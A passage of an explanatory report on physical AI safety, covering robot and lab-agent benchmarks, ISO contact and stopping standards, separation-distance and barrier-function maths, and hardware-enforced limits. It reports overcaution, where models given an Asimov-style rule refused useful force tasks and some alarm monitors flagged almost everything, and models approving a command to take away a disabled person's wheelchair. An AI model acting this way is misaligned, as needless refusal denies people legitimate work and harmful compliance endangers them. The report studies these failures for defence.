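where $S$ is the share of tasks with a plan that is both workable and safe, $F$ is the share with a workable plan, and $I$ is the share in which the plan avoids the danger, whether or not it would work. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, $F$ is 52.5% and $I$ is 52.0%, so the formula predicts that about 27% of tasks will end both successfully and safely.

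The close fit is partly built in, because by definition $S$ equals $F$ multiplied by the share of workable plans that are safe. The data also show that models avoid danger about as often in workable plans as in plans overall. A bigger model can therefore complete more tasks safely without being any better at avoiding danger. Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of workable plans by 26.8 percentage points but the share that avoided danger by only 4.5.

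Models were more likely to miss a danger when the safe plan required extra steps, as in the drawer example. They also had particular trouble with social dangers such as invasions of privacy, although those tasks needed shorter plans. Every scene was described accurately in text, so the models didn't have to notice the child themselves. A model controlling a real robot would also make errors of perception.

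Most of these published scores are for models that their developers have since replaced. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, describes an earlier study in which models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away a disabled person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Current models might well refuse. But RoboHarm used models that were new in September 2026, and the December tests of Claude used the latest generally available ones, so the age of the models can't explain all the failures.

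### Unsafe contact in successful runs

VLA benchmarks usually count a run as a success if the object ends up in the right place. A robot can therefore slam a bottle into a shelf, knock over the salt and still be scored as successful. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks of two popular simulated benchmarks unchanged and adds a second score for how the robot behaves during the run.

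Researchers checked for eight kinds of fault, including contact forces above 200 newtons, pushing an unrelated object more than 5 millimetres, and tilting a held object more than 15 degrees while carrying it. Each check applied only where it suited the task, so a robot could tilt a wine bottle to put it in a rack. Fifteen vision-language-action models (VLAs) succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one limit. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one.

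These percentages lump together trivial and serious faults, so Fan and colleagues also measured severity. For a quantity $x$ that exceeds its limit $x_{\text{safe}}$, the score is

$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{x - x_{\text{safe}}}{x_{\text{severe}} - x_{\text{safe}}}\right)$$

where $x_{\text{severe}}$ is usually twice the limit. A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1, although both count as one unsafe run.

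Models that succeeded more often didn't always move more safely. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B, but kept within the limits in 72.0% of its runs, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B. Part of the reason may be that a robot that never reaches the shelf can't exceed the limits by hitting it.

The simulated kitchens contained no people, and the 200-newton limit is a stand-in taken from a technical specification on contact between robots and people, so a run that exceeds it might only dent a cupboard. Simulated contact forces also differ from real ones. Fan and colleagues found unsafe successes in a trial with a real arm, which suggests that the problem isn't just a product of the simulation, but the trial was too small to establish a rate. These faults are mostly failures of control, and a robot could commit them even if its planner understood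 the scene perfectly.

### Hazards in the laboratory

Laboratories contain many semantic hazards. For example, two clear liquids can look identical but react violently when mixed. The agents that run today's automated laboratories mostly work through commands and data files, so they would not detect an open bottle of solvent beside a heater they had just switched on. A robot with cameras could see the bottle, but the model controlling it would still have to recognise the danger.

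An early test, LabSafety Bench by Zhou and colleagues, has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios with open questions about what could go wrong. The models tested did well on multiple choice, but none scored above 70% at identifying hazards in the scenarios.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using pictures from cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists, taken at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. Its 164 tasks fall into four levels of risk. The robot may go ahead with harmless tasks and should check its work on low-risk ones. At moderate risk it should stop and alert someone, and at high risk it should refuse.

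| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 92.0% | 76.4% | 77.1% | 73.2% |
| Open-ended safety score | 87.3% | 53.7% | 52.6% | 51.2% |
| Plans that passed | 85.4% | 50.0% | 42.1% | 41.5% |

People scored about five percentage points lower on the open-ended test than on the multiple-choice test, while these three models scored more than 20 points lower. This is probably because a multiple-choice question lists the hazard among its answers, whereas a robot at a lab bench has to identify the hazard without a list. This also casts doubt on the 92.3% in ASIMOV-2.0, since those questions were multiple choice.

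GPT-5.2 underestimated the risk in about a third of cases at the two most dangerous levels, compared with 5.5% for people. It had helped write the tasks, which if anything should have made them easier for it. The test covered only written plans, and no robot carried them out.

### Google's tests of its own robots

Gemini Robotics ER 2, the embodied reasoning model that Google DeepMind released in July 2026, can watch for people while a vision-language-action (VLA) model carries out the task. Hansen and Xu report that it stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume only when the area was clear. They also report that it beat its predecessor and rival models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. They don't say how many trials they ran with the humanoid or how many stops the model missed, so their account shows that the model can do this but not how reliably.

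The model may react too late. According to Google's developer guide, it receives at most one camera frame a second, so a person can be in view for almost a second before the model receives a picture of them. If the model then takes another second to respond, someone walking at 1.4 metres a second has come almost three metres closer. A stop triggered by the model can add to a safety-rated function, which uses dedicated sensors and has a stated probability of failure, but it can't replace one.

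With ER 2, Google also released ASIMOV-Agentic, a test of planners that direct a VLA or other tools. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Google DeepMind, 2026). If a user wants a robot to move a pan and the picture doesn't show whether the pan is hot, the planner should ask. This skill was missing when Robocurve blurred the images. Hansen and Xu leave the detailed results to a separate technical report.

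Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November with a feature that steers the robot around hazards while it moves. In Google's evaluations, this raised safe task completion by 43% around people and by 33% around obstacles, according to NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe*. NDTV doesn't give the underlying rates. If the gain is relative, safe completion around people could have risen from 30% to 43%, which would still be too low for a robot to work near anybody, or from 65% to 93%.

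"Safe task completion" is also a mixture, like $S$ in the formula above. It rises when a robot avoids people more often, but also when a robot drops fewer things without getting any better at avoiding people. Reporting collisions, unnecessary stops and unfinished tasks separately would show which happened.

UA.News reports a score of 98.8% for resistance to harmful requests with Google's Gemini 4 Argon in the system, compared with 73.5% for ER 2. KV.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* gives 99.5% and 82%, respectively.

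Google built the models, wrote most of these tests and chose which results to announce. But it has also published weak scores, including those for judging what a robot can lift, and released the ASIMOV-2.0 and ASIMOV-Jailbreak tests so outsiders can repeat them. A developer that can see a test while training a model may still improve the score more than the behaviour, even without meaning to. Robocurve's experiments are better evidence in this respect because Robocurve published all 300 RoboHarm trials with video, but it has not tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 in them.

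### False alarms

All five tasks in RoboHarm were dangerous, so a robot that refused every instruction would have got a perfect safety score, even though it would be useless. A good test therefore also needs harmless situations that look alarming, such as a cook chopping vegetables quickly with a large knife.

*EgoSafetyBench* (Panpatil, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests models that watch a robot's camera feed and raise an alarm when something is unsafe. It contains 1,200 scenarios, many of them in pairs or series that differ in one visible detail. The ten models tested often recognised that a video contained a hazard but missed the moments when it was present. Misleading signs in the scene made all ten perform worse, and the most vulnerable missed up to a third of the hazards. Some models seemed to resist the signs only because they raised the alarm at almost everything.

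False alarms are an even bigger problem for an automatic guard than for a human reviewer, because the guard checks far more often. A guard that checks once a second and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks would stop the robot 288 times in an eight-hour shift, and the owner would probably switch the guard off within a week.

Written safety instructions have the same drawback. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025), researchers tested models that plan how hard a robot should push or pull. They added Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, to the prompts and told the models to set the force to zero if they might break it. The models then planned fewer harmful movements, but they also refused useful tasks that needed force. Opening a stuck jar or pulling someone out from under a fallen shelf, for example, takes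 a lot of force.

### Does better reasoning make a robot safer?

Giving a model more time to reason usually helps it recognise danger. Every model in ASIMOV-2.0 benefited from more reasoning, and Sun and colleagues found that reasoning models assessed laboratory risks more accurately. The results from DESPITE are less consistent. Switching on reasoning raised the share of safe, workable plans by 37.4 percentage points for one DeepSeek model, but lowered it by 4.9 and 12.5 points for two Qwen models. GPT-5 and two Gemini models were well ahead of the rest at avoiding danger, but their developers don't publish how they trained them, so outsiders can't tell how much of that lead was due to reasoning.

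Reasoning also takes time. Fable took a median of 23 seconds to refuse to stab the doll, which is fast enough before a task starts but too slow if a child runs up during it. Smaller models respond faster and can run on a robot, but they are worse at recognising danger. In ASIMOV-2.0, GPT-5 Mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying the likely injury. Developers can have a large model check the plan and a small one watch the scene, but then the model with poorer judgement does the job that needs the quickest reaction.

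A correct judgement may also have little effect on how the robot moves. In the Artificial Analysis test, telling the models that a dish was fragile didn't stop most of them from breaking it. A planner can decline to start a task or pass on a warning, but the VLA and the controllers beneath it determine how hard the robot grips.

Training the VLA is a more direct remedy. Fan and colleagues used their safety scores to train Physical Intelligence's π0.5 to favour safe runs over unsafe ones. The share of runs within all the limits rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, which cut unsafe runs by almost two fifths. The gain was measured on one group of simulated tabletop tasks, and training and testing used the same definition of safety, so it may be smaller in a real kitchen with a child present.

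## How are a robot's force, speed and movement limited?

Engineers can set actuation limits without waiting for models with better judgement. These are bounds on what a machine may physically do, such as a maximum force, speed or reach. The best limits hold whatever the model outputs. Most methods of limiting a robot are older than AI-controlled robots, and the simplest is to make the arm light.

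### Light arms and soft joints

A moving part of mass $m$ and speed $v$ has kinetic energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

and in a collision some of that energy goes into the person. Doubling the mass doubles the energy, but doubling the speed quadruples it. An arm with 10 kilograms of moving parts has 20 joules at 2 metres a second. At 0.25 metres a second it has 0.31 joules, about as much as a 200-gram phone that has fallen 16 centimetres. Slowing a robot down is therefore very effective, but it depends on a working speed control, whereas no software fault can make a light arm heavy.

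The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) relies on light arms to limit the force of a collision with AIR, a wheeled humanoid that manufacturers are now testing. The motors and gearboxes sit in the torso and move the arms through tendons, so the arms weigh very little and give way on contact. The company's announcement includes no impact measurements. Anything the robot holds adds to the moving mass, so the arm's low weight offers less protection when it swings a 5-kilogram casting.

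Joints can also be made soft, either with springs or with controllers that correct position errors gently. If an arm traps someone's hand on the way to its target, it keeps pressing because its joints have not reached their target angles. A soft joint presses less hard at the same distance from its target angle, but it also positions parts less precisely.

Designers can cap the torque $\tau$ as well, although the resulting force depends on the distance $r$ between the joint and the point of contact:

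$$F = \frac{\tau}{r}$$

A joint capped at 30 newton-metres of torque can press with 50 newtons 60 centimetres away, but with 150 newtons 20 centimetres away. A finger caught near the robot's elbow is therefore in more danger than one caught under its gripper.

### Fences, interlocks and stops

A fence keeps people out of the robot's reach. Its gate has an interlock, a device that blocks an action unless a condition holds, so the robot can run automatically only while the gate is closed. Opening the gate triggers a protective stop. Closing it must not restart the robot, because a technician may have closed it from inside. Someone has to reset the system deliberately, preferably from where they can see the whole area.

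Metal stops on the robot can limit how far its joints turn, even when the software has failed. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation* lists these stops as one way to shrink a robot's working space.

A fence doesn't protect a technician who has to work inside it. She typically moves the robot at a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres a second while holding a three-position enabling switch. The robot moves only while she holds the switch in its middle position, and it stops if she lets go or clenches her hand, since a frightened person may do either.

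Machinery standards distinguish three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once and the brakes engage | The arm may leave its path or drop its load |
| 1 | The motors bring the robot to a halt, then the power goes off | Braking relies on a working controller |
| 2 | The motors bring the robot to a halt, and the power stays on | A fault could set the robot moving again |

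An emergency stop, which a person triggers with a red button, must belong to category 0 or 1, so it ends with the power off. A category 2 stop needs a monitor that cuts the power if the robot moves. The latest standards also call for a "normal stop" for times such as the end of a shift. A normal stop must not accidentally release the load. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, having a normal stop should discourage workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

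### Contact limits in ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066

ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that install robots in a workplace. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2025 edition with the 2011 one and found that the chapter on robot design had roughly tripled in length. The new edition also includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people.

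It describes three ways of sharing that space. In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm by a handle. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops before anyone can touch it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too gentle to injure anyone.

For power and force limiting, the standard gives limits on force and pressure for 29 regions of the body. It distinguishes transient contact, in which the person can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part against something. According to IBF Solutions, the pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and the force limits for broad surfaces such as the side of an arm. Integrators have to measure the actual forces and pressures with special instruments.

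These limits determine how fast the robot may move. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning* (2022) notes that the permitted speed depends on the robot's mass and shape as well as on the tabulated limits. A simple model shows how. Treat the person's body as a spring of stiffness $k$ that absorbs all the energy of the impact:

$$\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_h} + \frac{1}{m_r}$$

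Here $m_h$ and $m_r$ are the moving masses of the body part and the robot. If $F_{\max}$ is 280 newtons, $k$ is 25,000 newtons per metre, $m_h$ is 40 kilograms and $m_r$ is 10 kilograms, the robot may move at up to 0.63 metres a second. If $m_r$ falls to 2.5 kilograms, the limit rises to 1.15 metres a second, so a lighter arm can get more work done.

Part 1 now has a separate class for very weak robots. A Class I robot has an arm that weighs at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second. Its protective functions may meet a lower reliability standard than those of Class II, which contains all other industrial robots. Part 1 also adds a function that limits a robot's speed so that it can stop within a set distance.

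The 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO (2025) explains that only an application can be validated as collaborative, and Hartmann and colleagues note that an application includes the workpieces and the task program. This kind of validation is harder for AI-controlled robots. An integrator can measure the contact forces of an arm that always moves the same cardboard box, but a robot that follows spoken instructions may pick up a screwdriver the next day. Someone then has to restrict what the robot may handle or test it with the most dangerous object it could plausibly hold.

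The standard also covers only workplaces closed to the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult, so a robot that meets it may still be unsafe near a toddler.

### How far away must a person be?

Speed and separation monitoring works only if the robot has stopped by the time a person can reach it. Suppose someone walks straight towards the robot at speed $v_h$ while the robot moves towards them at speed $v_r$. The sensors and controller take time $T_r$ to react, and braking takes a further $T_s$.

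The person keeps walking throughout and covers $v_h(T_r + T_s)$. The robot covers $v_r T_r$ before it begins to brake. At constant deceleration its average speed while braking is half its initial speed, so it needs another $v_r T_s/2$ to stop. The sum also includes margins: $C$ for how far a hand can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The separation distance is therefore

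$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + \tfrac{1}{2}v_r T_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Engineers usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second when they can't measure it. For a robot that moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, brakes in 0.3 seconds and has margins of 0.3 metres in total,

$$S = 1.6 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.19\ \text{m}$$

The person's walking accounts for more than half of this distance. Published examples are often shorter because the robots or sensors respond faster or the robots move more slowly. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculated about 0.8 metres for a small arm moving at half a metre a second. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculated only 0.24 metres for a larger arm, before adding the sensor's margins. That figure looks too low because it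 assumes that the arm can stop from 5 metres a second within 5 centimetres in 0.1 seconds. At constant deceleration, the arm would travel 25 centimetres in that time.

Now suppose that a model in the cloud has to notice the person, and that this adds one second to the reaction time:

$$S = 1.6 \times 1.4 + 1 \times 1.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.3 + 0.3 = 3.79\ \text{m}$$

If people can approach from any side, the robot needs about ten times as much clear floor. Slowing the robot to 0.25 metres a second with the same brakes reduces the required distance only to about 2.5 metres, because a person still walks for more than a second before the robot stops.

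The formula must use the longest possible reaction time, not the average. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) measured this time by having the robot's controller flash a light bulb in view of the camera. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice. If a model receives only one frame a second, an event just after a frame won't reach it for almost a second.

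### Safety-rated functions

Even a generous distance doesn't protect a person the sensor fails to detect. The standards therefore call for safety-rated functions and specify how reliable each must be, on a scale of performance levels from PL a (the least reliable) to PL e (the most). A PL d function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours on average, while PL b allows up to ten times that rate. IBF Solutions lists the default levels that ISO 10218-2 sets for several functions.

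| Function | Result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions cease | PL c |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions covered by the protective device cease | PL d |
| Enabling switch | Protective stop | PL d |
| Reduced speed | At most 250 millimetres a second | PL d |

The emergency stop has the lowest level because it is a backup to the automatic functions. It works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button. A designer may depart from the defaults after a more thorough risk assessment.

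Engineers can calculate these failure rates because they know how often switches, relays and circuits break. They often use two channels that check each other, so that a single fault stops the robot instead of disabling its protection. Component failure rates don't cover every way a neural network that detects people can fail, because it can, for example, miss someone crouching behind a pallet even when every component works.

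Testing alone would take too long to show that a detector is reliable enough. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million hours, testers would have to run it for about three million hours without a failure, according to the formula for flawless trials. Running nonstop, that would take one robot over 340 years, or a hundred robots more than three years.

Google DeepMind warns that its models' ability to detect people and stop work is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Bricher and Müller give a similar warning about their own detector, although it could tell a person's head from their arm and adjust the robot's speed accordingly. A cloud model's response time also depends on network traffic, so it may have no guaranteed maximum.

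### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

Switching off an industrial arm usually makes it safer, since brakes hold its joints. A two-legged robot, however, needs its controller to keep correcting its balance, so cutting its power can make it fall on someone nearby.

Suppose that a 60-kilogram humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres. The fall releases

$$E = mgh = 60 \times 9.81 \times 0.7 \approx 412\ \text{joules}$$

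The same robot has only 30 joules of kinetic energy when it walks at 1 metre a second. Cutting the power could therefore release almost 14 times that much energy, and the worker who pressed the button may be standing right beside the robot. A robot 1.7 metres tall can also land on someone more than 1.19 metres away.

A humanoid could instead stop walking but keep its balance controller running, or crouch before switching off. Both need working motors and software, which may be what has failed. An overhead cable can catch the robot in a laboratory but is impractical in a warehouse. AIR avoids the problem by using wheels, which suit flat factory floors but not stairs.

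Existing standards leave gaps for robots that move around and have to balance themselves. The engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most standards assume robots are fixed in place or stable when standing still. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the standard for personal care robots doesn't cover factories.

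The draft standard ISO 25785-1 would set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. A separate Part 2 would cover their installation. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, and robots used outside industrial workplaces, such as household humanoids.

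ISO has published the draft's scope but not its detailed requirements, so it is unclear what a humanoid would have to do when someone presses the emergency stop. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. Until the standard is finished, a factory that buys humanoids has to work out with the manufacturer how to stop them safely.

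### Safety filters

Stopping is a crude response when a robot could go round an obstacle. A safety filter is a program that changes or blocks a proposed movement if it would take the robot out of a set of safe states. The filter receives each movement the VLA proposes and passes on the nearest safe one.

A common type uses a control barrier function, $h$, which is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. The filter permits only movements that satisfy

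$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys this condition therefore stays safe.

Suppose a gripper moves straight towards a vase $x$ metres away and has to stay at least 10 centimetres from it. Then $h = x - 0.1$. Approaching at speed $v$ makes $h$ fall at the same speed, so the condition becomes

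$$v \le \alpha(x - 0.1)$$

With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the gripper may approach the vase at up to 1 metre a second from 60 centimetres away, but at only 0.2 metres a second from 20 centimetres. If the VLA commands a steady 0.5 metres a second, the filter does nothing until the gripper is 35 centimetres from the vase. It then gradually slows the gripper, which is 3.4 centimetres from the 10-centimetre margin after one second and about half a centimetre from it after two.

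A larger $\alpha$ makes the robot brake later and harder. At $\alpha = 20$, the filter would not act until the gripper was 2.5 centimetres from the margin. The robot in the separation example takes 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 metre a second, so it would need 3.75 centimetres to stop from 0.5 metres a second and would cross the margin. The guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out the filter's commands.

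People are harder to avoid hitting than vases because they move. If someone walks towards the gripper at 1.6 metres a second, the condition with $\alpha = 2$ becomes $v \le 2h - 1.6$. Once $h$ drops below 0.8 metres, the permitted speed is negative, so the robot has to back away, which it can't do if there is a wall behind it.

### AEGIS and its remaining collisions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added such a filter, called AEGIS, to Physical Intelligence's π0.5 without retraining it. A vision-language model looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to get in the way. Another program finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure its shape. AEGIS then encloses the object and the gripper in two ellipsoids and keeps them apart. Among all the movements $\mathbf{u}$ that satisfy the barrier condition, it chooses the one closest to the VLA's proposal:

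$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{u}} \lVert \mathbf{u} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{VLA}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

This last calculation takes about a third of a millisecond, so it hardly slows the robot.

The team tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles such as milk cartons and wine bottles to 16 simulated tasks. Each task had two arrangements with 50 trials each, for a total of 1,600 trials. A trial counted as a collision if the obstacle moved at all.

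| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without a collision | 18.69% | 77.85% |
| Tasks completed | 50.88% | 68.13% |

The robot also completed more tasks with the filter, because without it the robot often knocked over an obstacle that then blocked or covered the object it was supposed to pick up. The gain was smaller on long tasks, where completion rose from 35.75% to 43.75%. AEGIS sometimes steered the gripper around an obstacle into a position unlike any in the VLA's training data, and the VLA then failed to finish the task.

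Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. More than a fifth of the trials still ended in a collision, which they attribute mainly to errors before the calculation, such as picking the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size. The proof helps narrow down where to look for failures, but it can't prevent collisions caused by the vision system's mistakes. AEGIS also protects mainly the gripper, so another part of the arm could hit something. The obstacles were stationary, so the results provide little evidence about safety around people.

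### What force and distance limits miss

A robot can stay within its speed and force limits and still cut someone. For example, it might move a kitchen knife at 0.1 metres a second and press with 5 newtons, both far below the Class I limits. If the knife's tip has an area of 0.1 square millimetres, that force produces a pressure of 5,000 newtons per square centimetre, a thousand times the pressure of the same force spread over one square centimetre.

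The standard's pressure limits would forbid such contact, but a robot that measures force at its joints doesn't measure the pressure at the blade. Integrators normally keep pressure down by rounding edges and padding surfaces, which doesn't help if the robot picks up a knife by itself. For a known task, *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* describes a better solution, which is to confine the arm to a region above the cutting board. This works because someone has decided in advance where the blade will be.

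For less predictable tasks, developers can add a check of whether a movement would be dangerous in its context. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested two such checks on simulated household tasks, pairing each dangerous task with a harmless one that needed nearly the same movements. A VLA trained only on harmless tasks plugged something into a socket in 47% of harmless trials and 44% of dangerous ones, so the difference evidently had little effect on its behavior.

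The first check uses written rules. Every object has labels such as "liquid source", "metal tool" or "valuable", and the rules block certain combinations, for example pouring a liquid source onto a live electrical object. If a rule matches, the robot stays still. The rules blocked all the dangerous tasks they were written for and allowed the harmless ones. This result is less impressive because the simulator supplied correct labels for every object. A real robot would have to work out from a camera image whether a mug contains water.

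Rules also cover only the situations their writers anticipated. The rule about liquids and electricity applies to pouring and tilting, so as written it would not stop a robot from carrying a full glass over an extension lead.

The second check uses a separate vision-language model to judge whether the next step could cause harm. This needs no labels and could in principle catch dangers that nobody listed. With Qwen3-VL-32B, the check worked well on electrical and privacy hazards but missed every case of a robot throwing away valuables, such as a gold ring. It raised the most false alarms about fire, apparently because visible flames made harmless scenes look dangerous. Such a check also uses the same kind of model as the planner it supervises, so it may miss the same hazards.

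Both checks work best before the robot reaches the critical position, which is when Chen and colleagues mainly applied them, because a late stop can itself be unstable. When blocked, their robot holds still and may also open its gripper, which could damage a laptop if the robot were holding a glass of water above it.

*Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gu, Cheng and Gao, 2026) uses a language model to identify unsafe relationships, such as liquids above electronics, and a control barrier function to prevent them. While the robot holds a full glass, the space above the laptop is off limits, so the robot can go around it. This method would handle the extension lead too, but only if the language model identified the danger and the map showed the lead in the right place.

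### Protection that doesn't depend on the model

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, argues that text-based safeguards can't verify whether a movement respects physical limits. It recommends checks during operation and hardware that blocks unsafe commands. The main argument for making these checks and hardware independent of the model is that they are then unlikely to fail at the same time as the model.

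Suppose a model commands a dangerous movement once every 1,000 hours, and a protective layer misses one such movement in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, a dangerous movement gets through once in a million hours. Now suppose the layer uses the same camera as the model, and a smear on the lens causes half of the model's dangerous movements. If the smear also prevents the layer from detecting those movements, one gets through about every 2,000 hours, which is 500 times as often.

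To be independent, a limit therefore needs separate sensors and processors as well as a separate program. The model must also be unable to change the limits. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires checksums for safety settings, which reveal whether a setting has changed. AEGIS is only partly independent by this measure, because its calculation is separate from the VLA but its information about the scene comes from cameras and another AI model.

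Independent protection can detect only a few kinds of danger. A laser scanner can detect legs near a robot, but not that the robot is about to pour boiling water into a plastic bag. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), Hamed Hassani of the University of Pennsylvania argues that safety "can't rest on a single guardrail at the end" and that developers should add checks at several stages.

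The two kinds of protection can work together. In Bricher and Müller's experiments, a detector that recognised people let the robot finish its work up to 15% faster than conventional safety technology did. A factory could use such a detector to slow the robot early and steer it away from people, and a safety-rated scanner to stop it at the minimum distance. If the detector missed someone, the scanner would stop the robot abruptly, and the robot would lose a few seconds of work but would not hit the person.

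## How are laboratory instruments kept within safe limits?

Most of the danger around a robot arm comes from its movement, so fences and protective stops deal with much of it. Laboratory instruments usually move little, but they can expose people to heat, pressure, chemical reactions and laser light, and a mistake can also destroy an irreplaceable sample. Stopping is also less effective for instruments than for arms. Brakes hold an arm in place when it loses power, but a reaction keeps releasing heat after the heater is off, and a power cut may also stop the pump that was cooling it.

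Limits on single commands give less protection on laboratory instruments than on robots, because commands that are harmless one at a time can be dangerous in sequence.

### Two permitted commands

Suppose an agent controls the heater and the vent valve of a glass vessel half full of water. The heater's driver accepts any temperature up to 150 °C, and the valve's driver accepts "open" and "close". The agent closes the valve to stop the water evaporating, then sets the heater to 120 °C. Both drivers accept their commands, but the vessel is now sealed. If the air inside was at 20 °C and a pressure $P_0$ of 1 bar when the valve closed, the pressure rises to roughly

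$$P = P_0\,\frac{T}{T_0} + P_{\text{steam}} = 1 \times \frac{393}{293} + 2.0 \approx 3.3\ \text{bar}$$

where $T_0$ and $T$ are the absolute temperatures before and after heating, and $P_{\text{steam}}$ is the pressure of steam at 120 °C. That is 2.3 bar above the pressure outside, which could burst a vessel built to withstand 1 bar. With the valve open, the water would simply have boiled at 100 °C.

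Lowering the heater's limit to 90 °C would prevent the accident, but it would rule out every experiment that needs a higher temperature. A better rule lets the heater exceed 90 °C only while the vent is open. Enforcing it requires software that tracks the state of both devices, which neither device's driver does.

*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia where the glass door of a powder dispenser has broken because a programmer left out the command to open it. Limits inside a single device didn't help, because those in a robot arm may keep it from hitting the floor but not a door or a second arm.

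### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, which the company opened to selected laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026, puts the limits in the instrument's driver. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (Forlini, 2026) describes one intended use, in which microscopes search for a type of molecule at all hours with nobody present. The limits would then have to work without a technician.

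To connect a heater, someone first gives it a driver with a few simple commands. A "read" command gets a value, such as the current temperature, and a "write" command sets one. The driver also announces the heater on the network in a standard format so an agent can find it.

The user then adds tags, which are notes in ordinary language about things the code doesn't reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm. This information often exists only in a paper manual or in somebody's memory. Users can write the tags themselves or let an agent interview them about their equipment. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The agent reads this file before it uses the device.

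An agent can call the device as a tool through the Model Context Protocol (an earlier Anthropic standard for connecting models to software), type commands at a command line, or write a script. Scripts suit long jobs and jobs too fast for the agent to think about each step. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), an account by one of the first users, says the newer standard enforces bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model, so the limits should hold whichever method the agent uses.

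So the driver of a heater limited to 150 °C should refuse a command for 200 °C, whether a person or a model sends it. But a limit on one device would not catch the sealed vessel. Outsiders also can't easily judge how strictly the drivers enforce limits. Two days after the launch, noze found no public specification, written security model or tests for checking that a driver complies. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that Anthropic had set no date for releasing the standard openly.

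### Results from the pilots

The only published safety test comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where an agent ran a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and several cameras. The researchers created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved. Even if the six were a random sample of possible faults, this result would be compatible with the system missing almost 40% of them. All six were cases of a device not being ready, so the test didn't cover wrong limits or dangerous sequences of steps.

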